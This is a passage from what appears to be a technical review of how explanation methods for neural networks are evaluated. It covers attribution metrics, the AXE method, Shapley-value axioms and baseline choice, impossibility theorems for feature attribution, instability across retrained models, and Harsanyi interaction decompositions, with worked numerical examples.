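The distance between two maps is 0 if they are identical, √2 (about 1.41) if they have nothing in common, and 2 if they are exactly opposite. Most pairs were very close to √2. On the four CIFAR-10 ResNets, the distance between any two methods was between 1.38 and 1.44, so their maps were practically unrelated.

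The exceptions include gradient times input and LRP, which were 0.72 apart on LeNet, and gradient times input and DeepSHAP, which were 0.65 apart on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LRP, gradient times input and DeepSHAP verify one another well. But they also describe DeepSHAP as similar to LRP, so the agreement between those two is weak evidence.

The results for LeNet show how much the choice of metric matters:

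| Method | Bias, top 10% of pixels | Bias, top 50% of pixels | Unexplained features | Non-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.049 | 0.014 | 0.99 | not reported |
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 6.80 |
| LRP | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
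| Learned mask | not applicable | not applicable | 0.59 | 0.47 |

In this table, LIME has the lowest bias of any method on the top 10% of pixels and the highest on the top 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its erratic results to the small number of patches in a CIFAR-10 picture, which leaves many pixels with the same value. They don't combine the four metrics into one score, so the results don't establish which method is the most objective overall.

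### Can a wrong map have a low bias?

The bias metric comes closest to testing what Zhang and colleagues mean by objectiveness, but errors inside S can cancel. Suppose a method swaps the two Shapley values in the two-feature example and reports 0.3 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. The bias is zero if S contains both features, because the sums and lengths match, but it is 0.34 if S contains only the feature that the method ranks highest.

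Using a smaller S therefore helps, but the smallest one that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 still contained about 102 pixels. Shuffling a method's attributions among those pixels would not change its bias on that set, yet their definition of objectiveness requires the right ratio between the attributions of any two pixels. A map could break that rule for nearly every pair of pixels in S and still get a perfect score, because the averaging that makes the metric feasible to compute removes the information about single pixels.

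The Shapley value is itself an explanation method, so using it as the standard could also favour methods based on it. Zhang and colleagues reply that their metric does not favour such methods, since LRP got a lower bias than DeepSHAP, which is based on the Shapley value. On VGG-16, for example, LRP's bias over the top 10% of pixels was 0.0046, compared with 0.0077 for DeepSHAP.

This answers the charge of favouritism. DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values, and it scored badly on the metric because its approximation was poor. But a method that computed the values exactly, with the same baseline, would have zero bias by definition. Researchers dispute whether Shapley values are the right thing to compute, and the comparison between LRP and DeepSHAP is no evidence that they are.

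Some explanation methods were never meant to compute contributions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that a metric should be used to evaluate an explanation only if the two have compatible goals. A gradient map, for example, measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so it can have a high bias and still describe sensitivity correctly.

### What became of the metrics

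Zhang and colleagues' metrics did not become a standard. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (*Unifying VXAI*, 2025) identified 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human judges and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreement on which metrics to use. The German research centre DFKI, where they work, keeps an online catalogue of the groups. The catalogue lists a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, apparently this one, among those that score a method by its similarity to Shapley estimates. The same entry cites Kumar and colleagues' warning that checking one explanation method against another may only spread their shared biases.

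Newer metrics have not solved this problem either. According to *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, metrics that are supposed to measure the same property often rank explanation methods differently. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, call current approaches "pre-paradigmatic", meaning fragmented, hard to calibrate and without a common theory.

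One way to test explanations without knowing the right answer is to check whether they follow any rule. In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) trains a second network to predict an explanation method's maps from the original pictures. If that network cannot learn to do this, Tan concludes that the method is erratic.

Tan tried the idea on LIME's explanations of a handwritten-digit classifier, because LIME is known to give poor explanations when it tests too few altered pictures. With 10 altered pictures per explanation, the second network found 26% of the most important pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. With 100, it found about 64%.

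A method that returned the same map for every picture would be very easy to learn. Tan therefore also requires maps for the same class to resemble each other more than they resemble maps for other classes. But a method that traced the outlines of the digits would probably pass both tests, since outlines follow a simple rule and a 3 looks more like another 3 than like a 7. The test can expose a method that produces noise, but a method that produces regular maps can still be wrong about the network.

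### AXE: explanations as predictors

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, a method that evaluates an explanation by whether the features it names predict the model's output. AXE applies to models that take tabular data as input and produce a yes-or-no output.

Rawal and colleagues derive it from three principles. Under the first, local contextualization, a metric should allow the best explanation to differ between cases. Under the second, model relativism, it should also allow the best explanation to differ between models. Scoring maps against a hand-drawn outline of the horse breaks model relativism, because the outline stays the same whichever model is tested.

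Many metrics that use a linear model's weights as the correct answer also break this requirement, since they check only the order and sign of the features. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the first feature has almost all the influence on the output, while with 0.99 and 0.98 the two features have almost equal influence. These metrics would give any explanation the same score for both models.

The third principle, on-manifold evaluation, is that a score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data. The data manifold is the region where real data lie. Zhang and colleagues' metrics for bias, unexplained features and robustness all break this principle because they run the network on pictures with pixels painted over or halves covered.

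Rawal and colleagues have another reason for avoiding artificial data. Many metrics measure how well an explanation predicts the model's response to small random changes in the input. For any such metric, one can define a method that produces the best-scoring explanation. That method is LIME, SHAP or the gradient, depending on how the metric measures error and generates the changes, so choosing the metric amounts to choosing the winning method.

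AXE works as follows:

1. Take one case and its explanation, and keep only the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's answers for these neighbours to predict its answer for the original case.
4. Repeat this for every case and report the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers yes whenever a first feature, X₁, is positive and ignores a second feature, X₂. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), if an explanation names X₁, the nearest neighbours on that feature come from the two clusters on the right. The model answers yes for all of them, so they correctly predict its answer for the case. If an explanation names X₂, the neighbours come from the two upper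 clusters, where the model answers yes only about half the time. AXE gives the first explanation a score of about 1 and the second about 0.5.

A test that makes small changes to the important feature can't distinguish the two explanations in the same case. X₁ stays positive, so the model's answer never changes and both explanations score zero. Changes large enough to alter the answer are more likely to create cases unlike any in the dataset.

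In a realistic example, four methods explained why a neural network had classified one patient as diabetic. The gradient method gave the most weight to a measure of family history, while SHAP gave the most to blood glucose. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0 on AXE, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient method 0.4. A difference of 0.2 represents only one neighbour, so one patient's result is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

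The main experiment used deliberately misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues had shown how to build a model that discriminates by race or gender on real data but responds to an irrelevant feature on the artificial data that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation then names the irrelevant feature and hides the discrimination, which is called fairwashing. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten such models from three datasets, one on credit and two on criminal justice. They then compared the scores of explanations that named the race or gender feature with the scores of those that named an irrelevant one.

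AXE scored the true explanation higher than the false one for all ten models. On one of the models built from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the scores were 0.992 and 0.739. Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two metrics that alter features and measure how the output changes. The one that alters important features failed on three models, and the one that alters unimportant features failed on seven. Both run the model on artificial data, so the deception that fools LIME and SHAP can fool them too.

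This is a real advantage, but the task suits AXE unusually well. Each model's decisions on real data depend on a single feature. People who have the same value for that feature almost always get the same decision, so AXE is almost certain to give the true explanation a score near 1. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), reports the same results again, so it adds no independent confirmation.

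Explanations are harder to score when a decision depends on a combination of features. Suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. Neither switch predicts the output on its own, so with n = 1 even an explanation that names the right switches scores about 0.5. With n = 2 it scores 1. Rawal and colleagues suggest combining the scores for every possible n, which reduces the problem, but the correct explanation still loses some credit.

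AXE also ignores the signs of the attributions and their exact sizes. In the two-feature network, it would score the true values of 0.5 and 0.3 the same as the distorted values of 0.9 and 0.1. Zhang and colleagues' bias metric is meant to detect that distortion.

AXE does not need known correct explanations, but it assumes that a feature is important if it predicts the model's answers. A feature can predict them even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a lender's table lists each applicant's income in dollars and again in euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. Sorting people by either column gives the same neighbours, so with n = 1 an explanation that names the euro column gets the same score as the correct one. Rawal and colleagues' argument against other metrics also applies to AXE, because a method that searched for the features with the highest AXE score would get the best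 score by definition.

AXE's only information about a model is its answers on the dataset. Suppose a table of photographs has columns for "has a mane" and "has a watermark", and the two features always occur together. A model that uses only the mane column can then give the same answers as one that uses only the watermark column, in which case AXE scores any explanation the same for both. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reveal when two models reach similar answers in different ways, but AXE can detect this only if the models' answers differ somewhere in the data. Telling these two models apart would require testing a case such as a horse without a watermark, which is the kind of unfamiliar case that the on-manifold principle excludes.

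## Do axioms single out one correct attribution?

Zhang and colleagues treated the Shapley value as a pixel's true contribution. The usual justification is Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proof that only one way of dividing a joint payoff satisfies a few fairness conditions, or axioms. If every correct attribution has to satisfy these axioms, then the Shapley value must be the correct one.

### How the axioms lead to one answer

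The axioms apply to a game, which is a list of the payoffs v(S) for every set S of players, here the features.

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every set of other features.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
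- **Additivity:** if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

The two-feature network from the background section shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. Its output was 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with feature 1 alone, 0.3 with feature 2 alone and 0.9 with both. The rise from 0.1 is the sum of three simpler games. The first has the value 0.4 whenever feature 1 is present, the second has the value 0.2 whenever feature 2 is present, and the third has the value 0.2 only when both are present.

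In the game worth 0.4, feature 2 is a dummy and gets nothing, so by efficiency feature 1 gets 0.4. Likewise, feature 2 gets 0.2 in the next game. In the last game the features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 0.1 each. By additivity, we can sum these shares to get the Shapley values, 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.3 for feature 2. Any game can be written as a sum of games like these, so the axioms always determine exactly one division.

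In 1985 H. P. Young reached the same result another way, using monotonicity, the condition that a feature's attribution must not fall if its contribution to every set stays the same or grows. Lundberg and Lee built on this when they introduced SHAP, but they claimed that monotonicity made symmetry unnecessary. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. For the product of three features that all equal 1, one can add the features in a fixed order and credit each with the resulting change in the output. The last feature then gets all the credit. This method satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions but does not give the Shapley values, so symmetry is still needed.

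Researchers still cite uniqueness as a reason to use the method. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, describes the Shapley framework as the only attribution method with the four properties. But the theorem applies to games, and to turn a network into a game, someone has to decide what the output is when a feature is "absent". The axioms don't cover that decision.

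### The baseline is a free choice

The function f = x₁ + x₂ outputs 2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature adds 1 when it changes from 0 to 1, so the attributions are 1 and 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value and adds nothing, so the attributions are 0 and 1. Both answers satisfy every axiom, even though the function and input are the same.

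If the baseline is the average of the data, the attribution for a linear model is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its average. Suppose a loan model gives income a positive weight. An income of $50,000 then counts in an applicant's favour if the average is $40,000 and against the applicant if the average is $60,000.

Sundararajan and Najmi defend the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For example, a rejected applicant can't become younger but may be able to finish high school. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. They concede that users have to choose a baseline and keep it in mind when reading the result. Where no baseline is clearly best, they suggest averaging over many.

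*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses work by Merrick and Taly, who offer a related defence. They treat an attribution as a contrastive explanation of why the model gave this output rather than its output for some reference case. Changing the reference case changes the question, so two attributions can differ without contradicting each other. This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a decision has one correct attribution.

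The user must also choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a logistic model's output can be the log-odds, the probability or the final yes-or-no decision. Suppose the log-odds are 4x₁ + x₂, both features change from 0 to 1, and the decision is yes if the probability exceeds 50%. Feature 1 gets 80% of the credit for the log-odds and about 75% for the probability, but only 50% for the decision, because either feature alone would have been enough for a yes.

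### Many games from one network

An attribution method can fill in absent features from the data instead of using a fixed baseline. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional average, in which v(S) is the average output over cases that share the explained case's values for the features in S. An interventional average keeps those values and draws values for the other features without regard to them. Kumar and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, approximates an interventional average in practice.

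Sundararajan and Najmi show how much this matters with a model that outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. Nearly all the data are split evenly between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare case at (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare case is 25. Learning that either x or y is 5 identifies the rare case, so it raises the expected output by 22.5. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 11.25 each, and x gets half the credit although the model never uses it.

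This is consistent with the dummy axiom because the axiom applies to the game, where x changes the payoff, and not to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, yet the conditional method gave them non-zero attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise, so that no two patients shared a value, would have given all ten features identical attributions.

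People disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use should ever get credit. According to Kumar and colleagues, Merrick and Taly consider giving it credit paradoxical. But Adler and colleagues want to know what information a model relies on, even indirectly. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, an explanation that gives race some credit exposes the model's indirect reliance on race.

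The interventional average never gives credit to an unused feature, but it requires running the model on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. An interventional method may keep 2 and 3 for the first two and draw −1 for the third, although their product is 6. The model was never trained on such an input, but its output there can still change the explanation of a real one.

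The conditional average has a different problem with redundant features. Suppose the outputs of the two-feature network are conditional averages, and someone adds a third feature that is an exact copy of feature 2. The model's answers on real data stay the same, but there are now three players:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Copy of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 0.500 | 0.300 | – |
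| With the copy | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

Feature 2 loses more than half of its attribution. Feature 2 and its copy together get 0.267, less than feature 2 had alone, and feature 1 gains the difference. Kumar and colleagues warn that if feature 2 is a protected characteristic and the copy is a harmless-looking substitute, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures.

Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, propose using causal knowledge in such cases. A user who knows that feature 2 causes its copy averages only over orders in which feature 2 comes before the copy. The copy then adds nothing, and feature 2 gets the whole 0.267 that the two had shared. But feature 1 stays at 0.533, so adding the copy still changes the explanation. The method also gives up the symmetry axiom, so it can no longer rely on the original argument from uniqueness.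 Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends on how much the user knows about causes.

### Are these the right axioms?

Fixing both the baseline and the output still doesn't single out one attribution, because other axioms are just as reasonable. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the Shapley value for a fixed baseline with integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Each is the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms. Both lists include linearity, dummy, symmetry and a condition that changing a feature's units must not change its attribution.

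The axioms for the Shapley value and for integrated gradients differ in one condition. The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values.

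The function (x₁ + x₂)³ outputs 216 at (5, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Changing feature 1 from its baseline value adds 125 if done before changing feature 2 and 215 if done after, so feature 1's Shapley value is the average, 170, and feature 2's is 46. Integrated gradients divide the 216 in the ratio 5:1, which gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients result "a bit more principled" but do not claim that it is the only right one.

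Kumar and colleagues question additivity, which they quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein as calling "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Additivity works well for models that are themselves sums. But when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share, whatever its value. If the two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This split is defensible because neither feature contributes anything without the other, but it would mislead someone deciding which feature to change, since adding 0.1 to the first raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it.

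*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the stronger claim that exact Shapley values can give credit to features irrelevant to a prediction and none to relevant ones. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

For example, suppose an alarm sounds if either of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. If the first switch is on and the second is off, the first guarantees the alarm by itself and the second is irrelevant. Yet the second switch's Shapley value is −0.125, because learning that it is off makes the alarm less likely when the first switch's setting is unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the fault lies in counting every set of features, including sets that should not count in an explanation. The arithmetic is right, but a defender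 can disagree about what "important" means and answer that the value correctly describes expectations and was never meant to describe guarantees.

### What an attribution leaves open

Many users look at attributions to find out what would happen if a feature changed a little. Kumar and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. A model scores people by f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of 2. This person might conclude that a higher x would help, but any change to x would lower the score, because it peaks at x = 1.

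Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here μ is the baseline, which may be one input or a whole distribution. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the common, interventional version of SHAP are both complete and linear.

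With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution as the function's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. The function's behaviour elsewhere makes no difference. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One function is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at x = 1. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1, and the attribution alone can't show which function it came from. But if x increases to 1.1, the first function's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.8.

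Two functions can also behave identically near the input but have different attributions. A function that matches the steady climb near the input but starts from −9 at the baseline has an attribution of 10. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution.

They express the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and has only the attributions to go on. Let "it rises" be the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps this hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the output in fact falls. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. One who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any such guessing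 rule gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can do better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The proof uses pairs like the two functions above. Since both functions have the same attribution, the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, r, for each. Specificity is at most 1 − r, because the user wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for the rising function with probability r. Sensitivity is at most r, so the sum of the two is at most 1.

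The theorem has two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image or a training set normally does. The model class must also contain functions that have the behaviour being tested near the input and simple bends elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the local behaviour.

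The same argument applies to whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general. For very small changes in a feature, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 for the rising function and −2 for the falling one.

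### From the worst case to real networks

A worst-case theorem shows that misleading functions exist, but not whether training often produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often an attribution has the wrong sign in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is positive when a is greater than 1/n, but the attribution is positive only when a exceeds a threshold that is at least 2 for the baselines they consider. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign whenever a falls between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time.

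They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and abalone age. Three were sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks and chose 20 test cases. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each case, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy.

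The attributions then had to indicate whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 cut-off values for each test. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel slightly may barely affect the output.

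Their remedy is to skip the attribution and query the network directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, change the watermark many times and see whether the output changes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n random changes within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and without false alarms. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, however. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

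Their results don't show that the attributions are false. In the one-feature example, an attribution of 1 correctly gives the output's increase over the baseline for either function. The mistake is to read it as a prediction about small changes. A closer baseline would help with such predictions. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the rising function gets an attribution of 0.1 and the falling one gets −0.2. The theorem doesn't apply here because the baseline now lies inside the neighbourhood in question, but using this baseline amounts to querying the function directly. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work, although they expect similar results for it.

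### Correlated features and retrained models

Even if everyone agreed on a method and a baseline, retraining the model could change the attributions. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it decides every pair without ties; this sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether the attributions add up.

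The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first feature the larger attribution and another that gives the second the larger attribution. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. In the four-line proof, a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But one of the models gives the lower-ranked feature more attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Most of the conclusion is already in the assumption, so the important question is how often the assumption holds.

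Experiments by Caraker and colleagues suggest that the order of two features in a SHAP ranking often changes from one trained model to another. They trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on a breast cancer dataset that includes the perimeter and area of cell nuclei. These two features have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Among 20 small neural networks trained on the same data, this pair flipped 40% of the time, and 87% of all feature pairs flipped more than 10% of the time. Sampling noise in SHAP explains only a little of this. When they explained a single network 20 times, 11% of pairs flipped more than 10% of the time.

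Correlated features don't always have unstable attributions. In data from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none was unstable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. When correlated features are similarly important, instability could have serious effects. In a simulated lending system with five correlated types of income, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

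Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Lean accepted 305 theorems and lemmas and exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. The central theorem depends only on the Rashomon property. Their formulas for how strongly particular kinds of model favour one feature need further assumptions, one of which held only roughly in their own tests. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that real networks satisfy them. It also doesn't check the paper's prose, where Caraker and colleagues wrongly report that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, although SHAP has both properties.

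Their solution is to train many models, average the attributions and accept ties between equally important features. They claim that 25 models bring the rate of flips below 1%. That was true of their synthetic data, but for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data the rate with 25 models was still 30%. It reached zero only when they averaged all 50 trained models, which may just be because there was no other set of models to compare with. An average over many models also describes what such models tend to use, so it can be wrong about the one that made a particular decision.

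## Can an explanation be proved faithful?

The Shapley axioms restrict how a method can divide credit for an output, but they don't guarantee anything about how the network will behave, so some researchers have tried to prove statements about its behaviour. One group breaks the output down into the effects of combinations of features. Others use software that can prove a decision won't change, and one company has trained a language model to make its explanations correct by construction.

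### Breaking the output into interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which proposed the four metrics of 2019, later developed a way to separate out the joint effects that Shapley values hide. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, use a quantity that the game theorist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of features S is

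$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present and the rest have their baseline values. The formula takes the output for the whole set and removes everything that smaller sets already account for. The two-feature network from the background section had outputs of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with feature 1, 0.3 with feature 2 and 0.9 with both, so its interactions are

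- I({1}) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4
- I({2}) = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- I({1, 2}) = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2

These match the three simpler games in the section on axioms, and dividing each interaction equally among its features gives the Shapley values again.

Each interaction works like an AND rule, because it contributes only when all its features are present. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", for example, Ren and colleagues find an interaction among "take", "it" and "easy", which together mean "calm down". Hiding any of the three words removes the interaction's effect.

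Ren and colleagues' main theorem is about masked inputs, in which some features are set to their baseline values. An input with n features has 2ⁿ masked versions. For each one, the network's output equals the baseline output plus the sum of the interactions whose features are all visible. With only feature 1 visible, for example, the output is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. They conclude that the interactions faithfully represent the network's logic on that input.

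However, the theorem holds for any network, even one with random weights. There are as many interactions as outputs to match (counting the baseline output as one of them), so a perfect match is always possible. This makes one of the paper's experiments uninformative, which used several kinds of explanation to predict a network's outputs on masked census records. The mean squared error was 55.6 for Shapley values and less than 10⁻¹¹ for interactions, but the theorem already implies that the second error is zero apart from rounding.

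Another experiment had more chance of failing. Ren and colleagues trained two networks to imitate functions built from known AND and OR rules, then compared the strongest interactions with those rules. The overlap was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, where 1 is perfect. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, scored 0.87 and 0.90. The method therefore recovered rules from trained networks, but they were the kind of rules it is designed to find.

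### How many interactions are enough?

Ten features have 1,023 possible interactions, and a list that long explains little. The group's more substantial claim is that trained networks have only a few interactions of any size. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove this for networks that meet three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than the total number.
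- On average, the network's confidence in the correct answer rises as more features become visible.
- The average confidence does not fall too steeply as features disappear.

In a later paper, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, state the bound. The number of AND interactions with an effect of at least τ is

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^{\xi}}{\tau}\right)$$

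where ξ depends on how smoothly the output changes and usually lies between 1.9 and 2.2 in their measurements. If ξ is 2, doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bound, while the number of possible interactions is roughly squared. The notation leaves out a constant factor, so the bound describes growth and doesn't give a count for a particular network.

Not every function meets the conditions. Suppose a network reports whether an odd number of ten switches are on. Its output alternates between 0 and 1 as more switches are turned on, which breaks the second condition, and all 1,023 interactions are non-zero. The first condition also requires interactions among many features to be exactly zero, but in three language models with up to seven billion parameters, they were usually just close to zero. Ren and colleagues (2023) admit exceptions, but argue that these can be summarized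 as a simple effect and don't undermine the proof.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, reduce the conditions to two: the average output must rise as features become visible, and the rise must be smooth. Their bound also depends on how much positive and negative interactions cancel. They measured this factor but did not derive it, so the bound is partly empirical. They found heavy cancellation, which weakens the bound, in up to 13% of the inputs to image networks.

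Their experiments cover image networks, networks that classify 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The features were ten image patches, ten words or phrases, or nine regions of a shape. The experiments also included OR interactions, which contribute when at least one of their features is visible. On average, 10 to 79 interactions per input had a noticeable effect, depending on the network. The 100 strongest were enough to predict the outputs on all masked versions with an R² of 0.997 (1 is perfect).

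This is good evidence of sparsity in small sets of features. But 100 interactions are still a long explanation for ten words, and the result doesn't cover the other words in the prompt. Finding the interactions exactly also takes 2ⁿ runs of the network for n features, or about a thousand runs for ten features and a billion for thirty.

### Does a match show what the network computes?

Several sets of interactions can match the same outputs. For example, a single OR interaction of 1 can describe the alarm that sounds if either of two switches is on. So can AND interactions of 1 for each switch and −1 for the pair, where the −1 cancels the double counting when both are on. Both descriptions give the right output in all four cases. Zhang's group chooses the one with the smallest total effect, here the OR interaction. This makes the explanation shorter, but it is not evidence that the network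 computes an OR.

The baseline creates the same problem. If a model multiplies two features that both equal 2, a baseline of zero gives a single joint interaction of 4. A baseline of 1 for both features gives an interaction of 1 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair. Each set of interactions perfectly matches the model's outputs on inputs masked with its own baseline. Ren and colleagues (2021) point out that the match is perfect whichever baseline they use, and they adjust the baseline slightly to get fewer strong interactions. Some of the sparsity in their results therefore comes from their choice of baseline.

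In the 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues themselves raise the general objection against other methods, that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns to reach them. They argue that interactions are different because they are sparse and the same ones recur in different inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested the recurrence on a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The 100 most common interactions, out of about a thousand possible among the nine parts of the face, covered 83% of the strong interactions in an average photograph. For motorbikes in a 3D-shape network, the figure was 69%.

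Training also changes the interactions. In a network with random weights, most interactions involve a medium number of features. Early training removes these and leaves simpler ones. More complex interactions return later, as the network begins to overfit. So interactions reflect something the network has learned.

Interactions describe only how the output depends on the visible features. Zhang, Ren and Lou say that the whole network, rather than particular neurons, encodes an interaction. Two networks that give the same outputs on every masked input will have the same interactions, even if their internal steps are completely different. The group guarantees an exact summary of those outputs for a chosen input, baseline and set of features. Its proof that the summary can be short holds only under certain conditions, and the group has not proved that the summary describes the network's internal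 computation.

### Features that fix the decision

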